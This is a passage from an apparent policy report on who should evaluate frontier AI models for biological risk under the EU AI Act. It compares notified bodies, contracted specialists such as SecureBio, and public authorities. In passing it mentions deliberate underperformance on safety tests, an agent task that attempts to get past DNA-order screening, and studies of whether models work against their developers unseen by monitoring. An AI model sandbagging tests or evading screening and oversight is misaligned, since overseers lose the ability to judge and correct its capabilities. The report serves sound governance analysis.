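| Describe the harm scenario | Knowledge of past weapons programmes and attacks; microbiology | Work in biodefence or arms control; threat analyses that other experts have reviewed |
| Choose the capability and threshold | Risk analysis; knowledge of which steps are hard in practice | Earlier thresholds, with the reasons for them |
| Select or build tests | Hands-on microbiology or virology; test design | Recent laboratory work; tests that outsiders have checked |
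| Draw out the model's full ability | Machine-learning engineering; secure computing | Working evaluation software; logs and results that others could reproduce |
| Grade the answers | Subject expertise; statistics | Figures for agreement between graders |
| Compare with people | Trial design and statistics; biosafety; research ethics | Completed trials, with their approvals and published plans |
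| Test the safeguards | Adversarial testing | Weaknesses found earlier and confirmed by developers |
| Interpret and report | Judgement across all these fields | Past reports, scored against STREAM |

One person is unlikely to have all of this expertise. Even a virologist who builds AI agents would probably need help with the history of weapons programmes and with trial design.

### What the Code accepts as a qualification

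Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk being assessed. It gives three "indicative qualifications". A person might have a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk. They might have designed a published method for evaluating the risk, provided the method is peer-reviewed or widely used. Or they might have worked for three years in a directly relevant field, or have equivalent experience if the field is new.

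There is a good case for keeping the list this loose, because the field is young and some of its best practitioners learned on the job. Strictly requiring a doctorate in virology, for example, would exclude the engineer who found the fault in the logs.

A doctorate and years of experience show less about an assessor's competence than they seem to. A doctorate in microbiology shows that someone once completed a substantial piece of research, but not that they have worked at a bench recently or can get the best results from a language model. Three years of experience shows little about how well someone did the job.

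A published evaluation method is the most direct evidence of the three, since its creator has at least built a test that others can examine. But a person could qualify with a multiple-choice quiz that every new model now passes, without ever having run an agent task or a human study. Creating such a quiz covers part of one row in the table.

The list's main weakness is that it describes individuals, while the work needs a team. Five virologists with doctorates would all fit the list, as would five engineers with three years' experience each. Neither group would meet the requirement to combine the two kinds of expertise, but the Code doesn't specify how many people of each kind are enough. The list also omits trial design, biosafety, research ethics and the history of weapons programmes.

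Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, suitable information-security arrangements and, if they will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect those secrets. The Belgian laboratory would easily meet the requirement for expertise in the risk, but might struggle to meet the one for model evaluation until it hired engineers.

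The developer is responsible for ensuring that the evaluators are qualified, and it may accept the evaluators' assurance that they have enough staff. A notified body, by contrast, has to convince a public authority that it is qualified and has enough staff.

### The nearest existing credentials

Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 comes closest to covering the measurement itself. Its requirements for methods and measurement uncertainty would be valuable here, but accreditation works best when methods are stable. Lead in paint behaves the same way from year to year, and laboratories can check their results by measuring the same sample. Evaluators of frontier models must keep replacing their tests and revising their elicitation methods, and two evaluators may not have access to the same version of a model.

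ISO 35001 is a standard for managing the safety and security risks of handling biological material in laboratories. Meeting it would be good evidence that an organisation could host a laboratory uplift study, but a hospital laboratory could meet it without ever having used a language model. A security clearance shows that a government trusts someone with secrets, not that they can design a test. An organisation could hold all three credentials and still be unable to carry out the assessment.

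A qualification for the work as a whole would require agreement on the good practice that candidates should be tested on. In late 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* reported that developers and evaluators had not yet agreed on best practices for testing the biological risks of language models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of AI auditing in general, which found that auditors lack shared standards and tools. STREAM has filled part of the gap, for reporting. Appendix 3.4 of the Code names no certificate or licence, which suggests that its drafters knew of none that fitted.

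For now, those who need these assessments draw on skills from several organisations. The EU AI Office (2026) has been recruiting technology specialists whose tasks may include developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models. It has also hired a consortium for three years to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, contributes safety research and red-teaming, SecureBio (2026) develops the biological threat evaluations, and SaferAI models risks. Three subcontractors supply threat modelling, further CBRN expertise, and evaluation engineering.

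If a regulator wanted to create a formal qualification, it would do better to examine whole teams than individuals. It could also approve them for one kind of test at a time, as accreditation bodies do with laboratories. A team might then qualify to run knowledge tests long before it qualified to run a laboratory trial.

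## The case for bringing frontier models under notified bodies

Member states already approve notified bodies, and legislators could use the same system for frontier models. A developer would then need a certificate covering biological-capability risk before putting a model on the EU market.

If the Belgian laboratory tested a model under contract and found that it gives novices dangerous help, it could report this, but the developer could dispute the finding, release the model anyway and hire someone else next time. If the laboratory were a notified body with authority over models, it could refuse the certificate, and selling the model in the EU would be illegal. A public authority would have checked the laboratory's competence beforehand and could withdraw its designation for careless work. Article 31 would bar the laboratory from selling advice to the developer and require it to carry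 liability insurance. A voluntary arrangement can copy some of these features, but the developer can withdraw from it.

### Who has argued for mandatory assessment

Most of the proposals date from autumn 2023, when the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. At the time, most people called general-purpose models "foundation models".

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 briefing, *An EU AI Act that works for people and society*, makes the fullest case for notified bodies. It proposed that a notified body assess every foundation model before release, under the Annex VII procedure for high-risk systems. Accredited auditors would support the notified bodies, and regulators that lacked the expertise could bring in independent experts. The developer would have to prove that its model was safe. The institute compared foundation models with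 the riskiest class of medical devices in the United States because both are novel, complex and partly experimental.

The institute cited research to argue that self-assessments and contracted audits are worse than accredited third-party or government audits. One of the studies, by Bennett and colleagues (2013), found that vehicle emissions testing stations in New York State passed more cars when they faced more competition. A station that fails too many cars loses customers. Notified bodies are open to the same pressure, because the manufacturer chooses and pays them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues raise a similar worry in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* about AI evaluators that depend on repeat business from the companies they assess. Legislators could remove much of this pressure by having a public authority choose the notified body for each model and pay it from a levy on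 developers.

Others wanted mandatory outside assessment without notified bodies. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), written for the science-policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, called for independent auditors to lead tests for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Office and the Commission, as notified bodies do. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) suggested that the AI Office certify auditors for high-impact models, as a compromise between the negotiators rather than its ideal law.

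Some companies also accepted the idea, at least for competitors that kept their models closed. In *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum and three AI companies proposed that testers vetted by the AI Office examine closed models before release and that independent auditors check them afterwards. Developers who published their models and documentation would have been exempt from both checks. This exemption makes little sense for biological risk, because anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards.

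The negotiators also considered outside testing. In early October, the Commission raised the possibility of third-party audits for the most significant models, according to press reports relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, presented a fuller plan on 7 November. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes adversarial testing of high-impact models by internal or qualified external teams. The Commission would also have audited models and could have delegated this work to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers, according to Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*.

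This plan did not last long. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy called for a code of conduct instead of binding rules for the models (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). Ten days later the presidency circulated a new text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Its article on models with systemic risk relied on codes of practice and mentioned no outside tester or auditor. The timing suggests the three governments' opposition was decisive, although other countries and companies also lobbied against strict rules. After the final deal in December, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that the Act did not require independent auditors to oversee the internal testing of the most powerful models (Science|Business).

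In these proposals, only the Ada Lovelace Institute explicitly called for notified bodies. One likely reason the others did not is that notified bodies answer to national authorities, while the Spanish presidency argued that rules for general-purpose models needed more centralised oversight. There are few frontier developers, so the EU would gain little from having 27 countries designate assessors for them, and a developer could look for the most lenient assessor.

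Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argued against compulsory external testing on the grounds that red-teaming had no settled standards, qualified testers were scarce, and testers might learn the secrets of several competing companies. Google had an interest in the outcome because it would have had to submit to the tests. The argument about secrets is the weakest, because notified bodies routinely work for rival manufacturers under confidentiality rules. The lack of standards and the shortage of testers are still serious problems three years later.

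### What the law would need

Legislators would have to amend Chapter V so that providers of models with systemic risk need a certificate. They would also have to extend the Act's definition of conformity assessment to models and add biology to the expertise that Article 31 requires. The AI Office already supervises these providers and might decide that a certified model is dangerous, so the law would have to establish whose judgement prevails.

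The notified body would also need an assessment module for models that specifies which version the developer submits, whether its safeguards are on, which tests the notified body runs itself, and which later changes require a new assessment. Annex VII is a reasonable starting point because it allows a notified body to run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's, and to examine the trained model if all other means have failed.

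*A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that the product-safety approach cannot work for these models because they have no single intended purpose. This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but it is less convincing for biological risk, because legislators could specify the misuse in advance. Toy law similarly requires manufacturers to prevent choking, which can happen when a child uses a toy in a way nobody intended.

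Agreeing on a pass mark would be harder. Toy law sets numerical limits for certain chemicals, so a notified body can test a sample against them. Article 55 does not specify how much systemic risk may remain, and developers' own thresholds differ. Unless legislators chose a threshold, each notified body would have to decide how much biological risk the public should bear, which a private certification company has no special right to do.

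### The missing standard

Chapter V already provides for harmonised standards for general-purpose models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that codes of practice serve only until such a standard is available. But Article 55 does not provide for a certifier, so even with a standard in place, the developer would check its own compliance.

The European Commission has yet to request such a standard. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have given their AI work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Companies can use its standards to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the European Union presentation to national officials. The Commission's formal request to the two organisations is also about high-risk systems.

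JTC 21 is also behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). They asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They adopted their quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026)). The Commission reviews a finished standard before deciding whether to cite it in the Official Journal (European Commission's *General FAQ*). A committee with this much unfinished work is unlikely to produce a standard for frontier models soon, even if the Commission asks for one.

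Experts would also have to agree on what a standard should contain. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes safety benchmarks as still under development and calls for more standardisation and rigour. A standard could probably already cover how assessors choose graders, draw out a model's full ability and report uncertainty. It should not fix the test questions, because they would soon be out of date and developers could train on them.

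Stanford CRFM warned that a small group of industry representatives might dominate the writing of the standard. The Commission could avoid this by adopting common specifications, which the Act also allows for general-purpose models, but its officials would then need the technical knowledge themselves.

### The record in medical devices

Notified bodies have certified medical devices since the 1990s. Their best-known failure involved breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system, but the company filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010,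 after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court accepted that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation largely to national law. The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case other women had brought.

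The *Schmitt* ruling concerned the old device rules, but a module for frontier models could create the same problem. If the module required a notified body only to review the developer's procedures and documents, the body could certify the model without testing it, and a developer that concealed an alarming result could deceive it as PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland. The module would therefore have to require the notified body to run biological tests itself.

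Liability is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. After a biological attack, the victims would have to show that the notified body had been careless and that the model had made a difference to the attacker. If they succeeded, the damages could far exceed what any insurer would cover.

The EU adopted a stricter regulation for medical devices in 2017. It requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples of devices. Before a country designates a notified body, experts from the Commission and other member states help assess it.

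Fewer organisations qualified under the new regulation. In early 2019, just under 60 notified bodies held designations under the main directive it replaced. Only about 20 had been designated under the regulation when it took effect in May 2021. That number had risen to about 50 by 2025.

The shortage contributed to a long queue. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to Commission figures published the following January. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, certification took 13 to 18 months on average, almost twice as long as before. The association has an interest in drawing attention to delays, but the Commission's figures also show a serious backlog. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk,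 so that hospitals would not lose products they needed.

The extension suggests that the power to refuse a certificate may be limited in practice. Legislators had made certification compulsory, but they postponed the deadline when enforcing it would have removed useful products from the market. They would face similar pressure if European companies were about to lose access to the newest AI models because the notified bodies had not finished their assessments.

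### A timetable

The times for medical devices give a rough idea of how long certification might take for a frontier model. Organisations could apply for designation under the new regulation from November 2017, and the first, BSI's British branch, received it in January 2019, 14 months later. If its first client then waited the average time for a certificate, the two stages together would take

14 + 13 = 27 months to 14 + 18 = 32 months.

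Frontier developers release models much more often than this. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, roughly three months apart. At that pace, a developer would release nine or ten more models while waiting for its first certificate. A notified body needs designation only once, so later certificates would take 13 to 18 months, long enough for four to six releases.

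The EU would also have to change the law and write a standard first. The table adds these stages, with recent cases as a guide.

| Stage | Recent case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the AI Act | The Digital Omnibus, from proposal in November 2025 to entry into force in July 2026 | 8 months |
| Write a standard | EN 18286, from the Commission's request in May 2023 to adoption in July 2026 | 38 months |
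| Designate the first notified body | The 2017 medical-device regulation | 14 months |
| Certify the first product | Average in the 2022 survey by MedTech Europe | 13 to 18 months |

The EU could designate notified bodies while the standards organisations were writing the standard, in which case the whole process would take 59 to 64 months, or about five years (the lower figure is 8 + 38 + 13). If the Commission proposed the amendment in October 2026, the first frontier model would be certified between September 2031 and February 2032.

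This estimate may be too pessimistic. Notified bodies for medical devices handle thousands of applications, while those for frontier models might have only a few dozen a year. Some of the 13 to 18 months is also spent waiting for manufacturers to answer questions or supply missing evidence. A well-staffed notified body that worked alongside the developer during training might need only a few months. But the estimate could also be too optimistic, because the Omnibus passed unusually quickly, this amendment would be more controversial, and the standard would have to cover a field in which experts disagree about the tests.

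Even a three-month assessment would take up the whole interval between releases. A year's wait for a certificate is tolerable for a type of implant that a hospital may use for many years, but a frontier model could be out of date before its certificate arrived. Some supporters of certification would welcome slower releases because they would allow more time to find dangerous capabilities. But they would have to argue openly that the delay is worthwhile, because the existing procedures offer no realistic way to avoid it.

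### Certifying the process or a family of models

Supporters can reply that a notified body need not assess every release. For many medium-risk medical devices, the body approves the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical documentation of only a representative sample of devices. Similarly, under the AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn after it goes on sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider described in advance and the original assessment covered.

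A notified body could therefore certify how a developer writes its harm scenarios, tests its models and decides whether to release them. The developer could then release new models without waiting, as long as it followed the certified process. EN 18286 might be a basis for this certificate, although CEN and CENELEC wrote it for other parts of the Act and someone would have to add material on biology.

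A process certificate would show that the developer has good procedures, but not whether it follows them or how dangerous its next model will be. The breast implant maker PIP had an approved quality system and still filled implants with unapproved silicone. A developer can also follow a sound procedure and miss a new ability, particularly if its tests were designed for weaker models. Surprise checks on individual models would help with both problems, but the notified body would need staff who could run biological tests at short notice.

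Alternatively, the notified body could test one model thoroughly and issue a certificate that also covered its close successors. It would need a rule for deciding when a successor had become too different. The rule could not rely on the model's name, because a developer can add extensive scientific training to a model or connect it to biological software without renaming it. Vanschoren recommends reserving the most rigorous and expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. This recommendation is about which models the law should class as having systemic risk, but a notified body could use a similar approach to decide which releases need a full assessment.

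Suppose a developer releases four models a year and the notified body fully assesses the first. Each successor takes a short biology test, and a rise of more than 5 percentage points triggers another full assessment. If each model scores 4 points higher than the last, comparing it with the previous model would never trigger a full assessment, even though the fourth model scores 12 points higher than the first. The notified body should therefore compare each model with the last one it fully assessed. The third model, 8 points above the first, would then need a full assessment, while the second and fourth could go on sale without one.

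This would cut the number of full assessments in the example from four to two. But the third model would still have to wait for its certificate, and the developer would have a reason to make it score badly on the short test. So the notified body would have to run that test itself and check for deliberate underperformance. The delay would mainly affect the models whose biological abilities had improved most, which a developer would also be most eager to release.

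## The case for specialist evaluators engaged by the developer

A specialist who tests a model under contract needs no designation or European standard, and can start as soon as the developer provides access. In April 2026, SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation in the AI Office's CBRN consortium, had eight days to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. Even a fast notified body would probably need months. The Code of Practice already relies on such specialists, so nobody would have to amend the AI Act. But the developer chooses the evaluator, negotiates the terms and decides what to do about the results.

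### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. It may not store or analyse their questions and the model's answers without their express permission. Otherwise it could use the questions to prepare its next model for the same test.

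A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if its new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The earlier model, which the Code calls a safe reference model, must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. The new model must raise no materially different harm scenario and score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known change in its abilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

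Suppose a developer's main model has gone through the full assessment and scores 60% on a biology benchmark. A smaller, cheaper version that scores 57% could probably go on sale without an outside test, but a successor that scores 68% could not. The developer also can't avoid outside testing by improving its models in small steps, because a model that skipped the full assessment apparently can't serve as the reference for later models. However, a model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

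The other exemption applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If it then goes ahead alone, it has to take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that starts from nothing should therefore allow about

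20 + 20 = 40 business days, or eight weeks,

for the call and for the testing period that the Code gives as an example.

Some exemption of this kind is hard to avoid while evaluators are scarce, but it rewards developers for offering evaluators poor terms. A developer that offers short access and demands strict secrecy may find no qualified evaluator willing to do the work, and can then release the model without an outside test. Appendix 3.5 also doesn't specify how much weight developers should give to the missing evaluation. If its own tests put a model just below a threshold, one developer might reasonably conclude that it should treat the threshold as crossed, while another might note the uncertainty in its report and change nothing.

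### What outsiders add to internal testing

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but can't replace it. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh view. The Forum says an outsider can confirm the developer's work, test the model by other methods, or supply skills the developer lacks.

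If the Belgian laboratory were confirming a developer's work, it might rerun the tests whose results were surprising or close to the threshold. It might also check whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to cause harm or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or it could read the developer's whole argument for release and look for gaps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Such a review can expose bad reasoning, but it won't show whether the safeguards work as the documents describe.

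A specialist laboratory using its own methods would choose the tests itself or try to get round the model's safeguards. This is the most valuable service for a regulator because the result doesn't depend on the developer's choice of test. A conclusion is more credible when several independent teams reach it by different methods.

The laboratory could also write a set of questions for the developer's own staff to use. This would improve the internal assessment but would not provide an outside opinion on the model, because the staff would still run the test and interpret the score. A list of "external partners" in a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) may include both partners who gave this kind of help and partners who tested the model independently.

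The Forum is right that internal testing is indispensable, because a developer's staff can test a model throughout training and know which changes might have given it new abilities. But this doesn't settle whose judgement should prevail when an outsider disagrees with them. The Forum leaves that decision to its members, who have a commercial interest in keeping it.

### What developers had disclosed by November 2025

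In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight developers' outside testing, using their published documents and survey answers. The table shows its findings for one model from each developer.

| Developer and model | Outside biological testing | Deepest access for any outside tester | Longest continuous access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
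| OpenAI, GPT-5 | SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, and the US and UK government institutes | Version without refusals or filters | 2 to 3 weeks | After company review; OpenAI had the final say over its system card |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed organisations, whose work included CBRN risks | Filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Company staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports |
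| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed evaluators; subjects not given | Version without refusals or filters | More than 5 weeks | After company review |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None listed; the UK institute and Apollo Research tested for misaligned behaviour | Pre-release versions | Not given | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None listed; a Chinese state academy tested "general safety issues" | Version without refusals or filters | Not given | Free after release |
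| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | – | – | – |

Only OpenAI named outside organisations that had tested its model for biological risk. The models in the other documents may also have been tested, but those documents give outsiders nothing to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists SecureBio's subjects as virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and "world class biology", meaning knowledge that only a few specialists have.

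Google DeepMind's arrangement shows that external testing can have little influence on the final verdict. The outside organisations chose their own methods, and the company paid them for their time. Its own experts then decided how serious the raw results were and wrote them up. A reader of the technical report couldn't tell whether the testers agreed with that assessment.

### SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI models

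SecureBio's own reports, published since, give the most detailed public account of outside biological testing. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, or six weekdays. The Code's example gives 20 business days, but that includes time to design the tests, and SecureBio already had most of its tests. OpenAI switched off its biological safety filters, but the model itself could still refuse requests.

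SecureBio gave the newer version four question-and-answer tests and two sets of agent tasks. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. On the virology test the model scored 52%, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it, though experts often answered only some of the questions. The agent tasks were less conclusive. In the protein-design set, the model refused so often that there were few results to analyse. Sometimes it declined and then gave part of the answer.

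The scientists thought the refusals would probably limit the help novices could get, because the model left out practical details. It might still help experienced people find the main obstacles in a project and choose a direction. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". But it had not systematically tested whether users could get round the refusals, so its reassuring judgement about novices depends on safeguards whose strength it didn't know.

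For the next model, OpenAI also provided a version without trained refusals. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests and achieved the highest scores SecureBio had recorded on three of them. In one agent task, the model rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, recovering 82% of their performance on average. Another task tested whether an agent could get past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The version without refusals set a record, using a method that SecureBio considered inconvenient in practice, while the version intended for customers refused the task.

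SecureBio's scientists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts "meaningful" uplift on dual-use tasks, which serve both legitimate research and misuse. They based this opinion on conversations with the model, not on an uplift study. They also found that human input was still necessary because the model's judgement was limited.

The most worrying result came after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June. With its safeguards in place, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of harmless prompts correctly. OpenAI could still have acted on this before a wider release, but the timing is a problem for anyone who wants outside tests to inform release decisions.

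The two reports also show why an evaluator must state exactly what it tested. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on rare specialist knowledge, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model. In its April report, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored only 53%. Later changes to the model or a different test set-up could explain the gap of about six points, which is large enough to matter if a model is close to a threshold.

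SecureBio publishes the rules it follows for this work, which expand on a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It asks the developer for a version of the model close to the one customers will use and another without safeguards. It discloses any funding from the developer. It also keeps some test questions private, to check whether a model does suspiciously well on those it has shared. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings.

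These rules are a clear improvement on a summary written by the developer, but they bind only SecureBio.

OpenAI has continued to use outside testers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites internal and external testing to support the claim that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Anthropic's use of outside specialists

Anthropic has used outside biologists differently. According to *SecureBio*, a page in an unofficial index of Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, SecureBio helped develop several of the automated biological tests, including one group developed with the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. In the Forum's terms, SecureBio supplied skills rather than independently assessing the model.

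MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines Anthropic's conclusions about the chemical and biological risks of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already assumes that this model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so its assessment concentrates on whether the model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced a new automated test for this higher level of capability in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8. They urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

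The last of these proposals, an independent risk assessment, matters most because it would give readers a second opinion on whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion. Better tests alone would still leave the company to decide what the results mean.

### Control over the tests and their consequences

SecureBio itself is dissatisfied with the arrangement. It complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies between developers, that companies often define the scope of the tests, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. The title refers to the Anthropic model whose hacking ability surprised American policymakers.

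The November 2025 comparison supports the complaint about access. The complaint about scope doesn't fit SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's abilities but SecureBio chose the methods. It may fit other contracts better. For example, an evaluator hired only to check whether a model refuses dangerous questions could do excellent work without measuring the model's knowledge.

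The lack of any duty to act is the most serious of the three problems, though EU law partly addresses it. Article 55 requires the provider to mitigate systemic risks no matter who discovers them. An outside evaluator still can't stop a release, but a written warning from one would make it hard for the provider to plead ignorance. The AI Office can also request information from providers, who face fines for incorrect or misleading answers. It sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026, and independent external evaluations were among the subjects, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

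SecureBio's proposals are for the United States. It wants the federal government to require an independent biological evaluation of every model it buys or uses, and to protect developers from some legal liability if they submit their models for testing and deal with the risks found. It also wants standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models, and a national rule that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. SecureBio would gain work from the first two proposals. The purchasing rule is still attractive because it needs no new licensing system, but it wouldn't reach a developer that doesn't sell to the government. The liability protection would give developers a reason to act on bad results, which the Code leaves to the regulator. SecureBio accepts that policymakers would still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

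Developers reply that the field is young and that giving assessors access carries risks. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive only the information they need, so that the model and its training data stay secure. It also points out that there are few qualified organisations and no technical standards, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. These are good reasons to choose evaluators and share information with them carefully, but not to edit an evaluator's conclusions or leave the evaluator's name out of the report.

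After a series of incidents with AI agents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised much closer access through embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, asked that these evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asked companies to embed several organisations, covering a range of priority risks.

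OpenAI named its first four evaluators in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will study whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring would reveal it. None of the tasks the article describes concerns biology. Critics found the access narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

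OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. That is a fair answer for a first attempt, but it gives evaluators no right to insist on those interviews. An embedded specialist could be particularly useful for assessing biological risk, because they could track a model's abilities during training instead of first testing the finished model a week or two before release.

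### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The Code leaves developers to judge whether an evaluator is qualified and independent, but the AI Office has begun to work out its own criteria. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to a workshop on the requirements for external evaluators engaged by developers. It sought people who had evaluated models for systemic risk, for example through red-teaming or uplift studies, or who had published influential work on the subject. The workshop did not cover the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92.

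The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports on a 15 July meeting attended by experts from 19 of the 20 organisations the AI Office had selected. The AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have the necessary expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants mostly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns, and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

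A score would show the Belgian laboratory how much it is marked down for lacking engineers and for regularly advising the developers it tests. A public score would also make it harder for a developer to hire a weak evaluator and present the result as serious scrutiny. It would help less when a well-qualified evaluator gets only a week, or when the developer ignores the evaluator's findings.

The AI Office has also started to look at those terms. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announced a workshop on embedded evaluation for January 2027. The questions include how long evaluators should stay, who should resolve disputes over the scope of their work, and whether a regulator should grade them publicly. The AI Office also wants views on when a developer may redact or delay a report, and for how long. If it set limits that applied to every developer, an evaluator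 could publish bad news without first negotiating the right to do so.

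## The case for assessment by public authorities

A public authority with the right legal powers can order a developer to give it access to a model, whereas an outside evaluator has to negotiate with the developer over access, time and publication. Supporters of public assessment also argue that only a public authority can hold state secrets and answer to the public for the result.

The argument about access is hard to dispute. Legislators could require developers to submit their models to a private certifier, but a public authority would still have to punish those that refused. The argument about secrets is sound for national governments, whose intelligence services may know what attackers have tried. It is weaker for the European Commission, which depends largely on member states for intelligence.

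Public authorities also have to account for their work. In 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, replied with staff numbers. A private evaluator such as SecureBio doesn't have to answer questions from elected politicians. But a public authority may have political reasons to be lenient with a developer, such as avoiding a trade dispute with the developer's home country.

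### How an evaluation under Article 92 works

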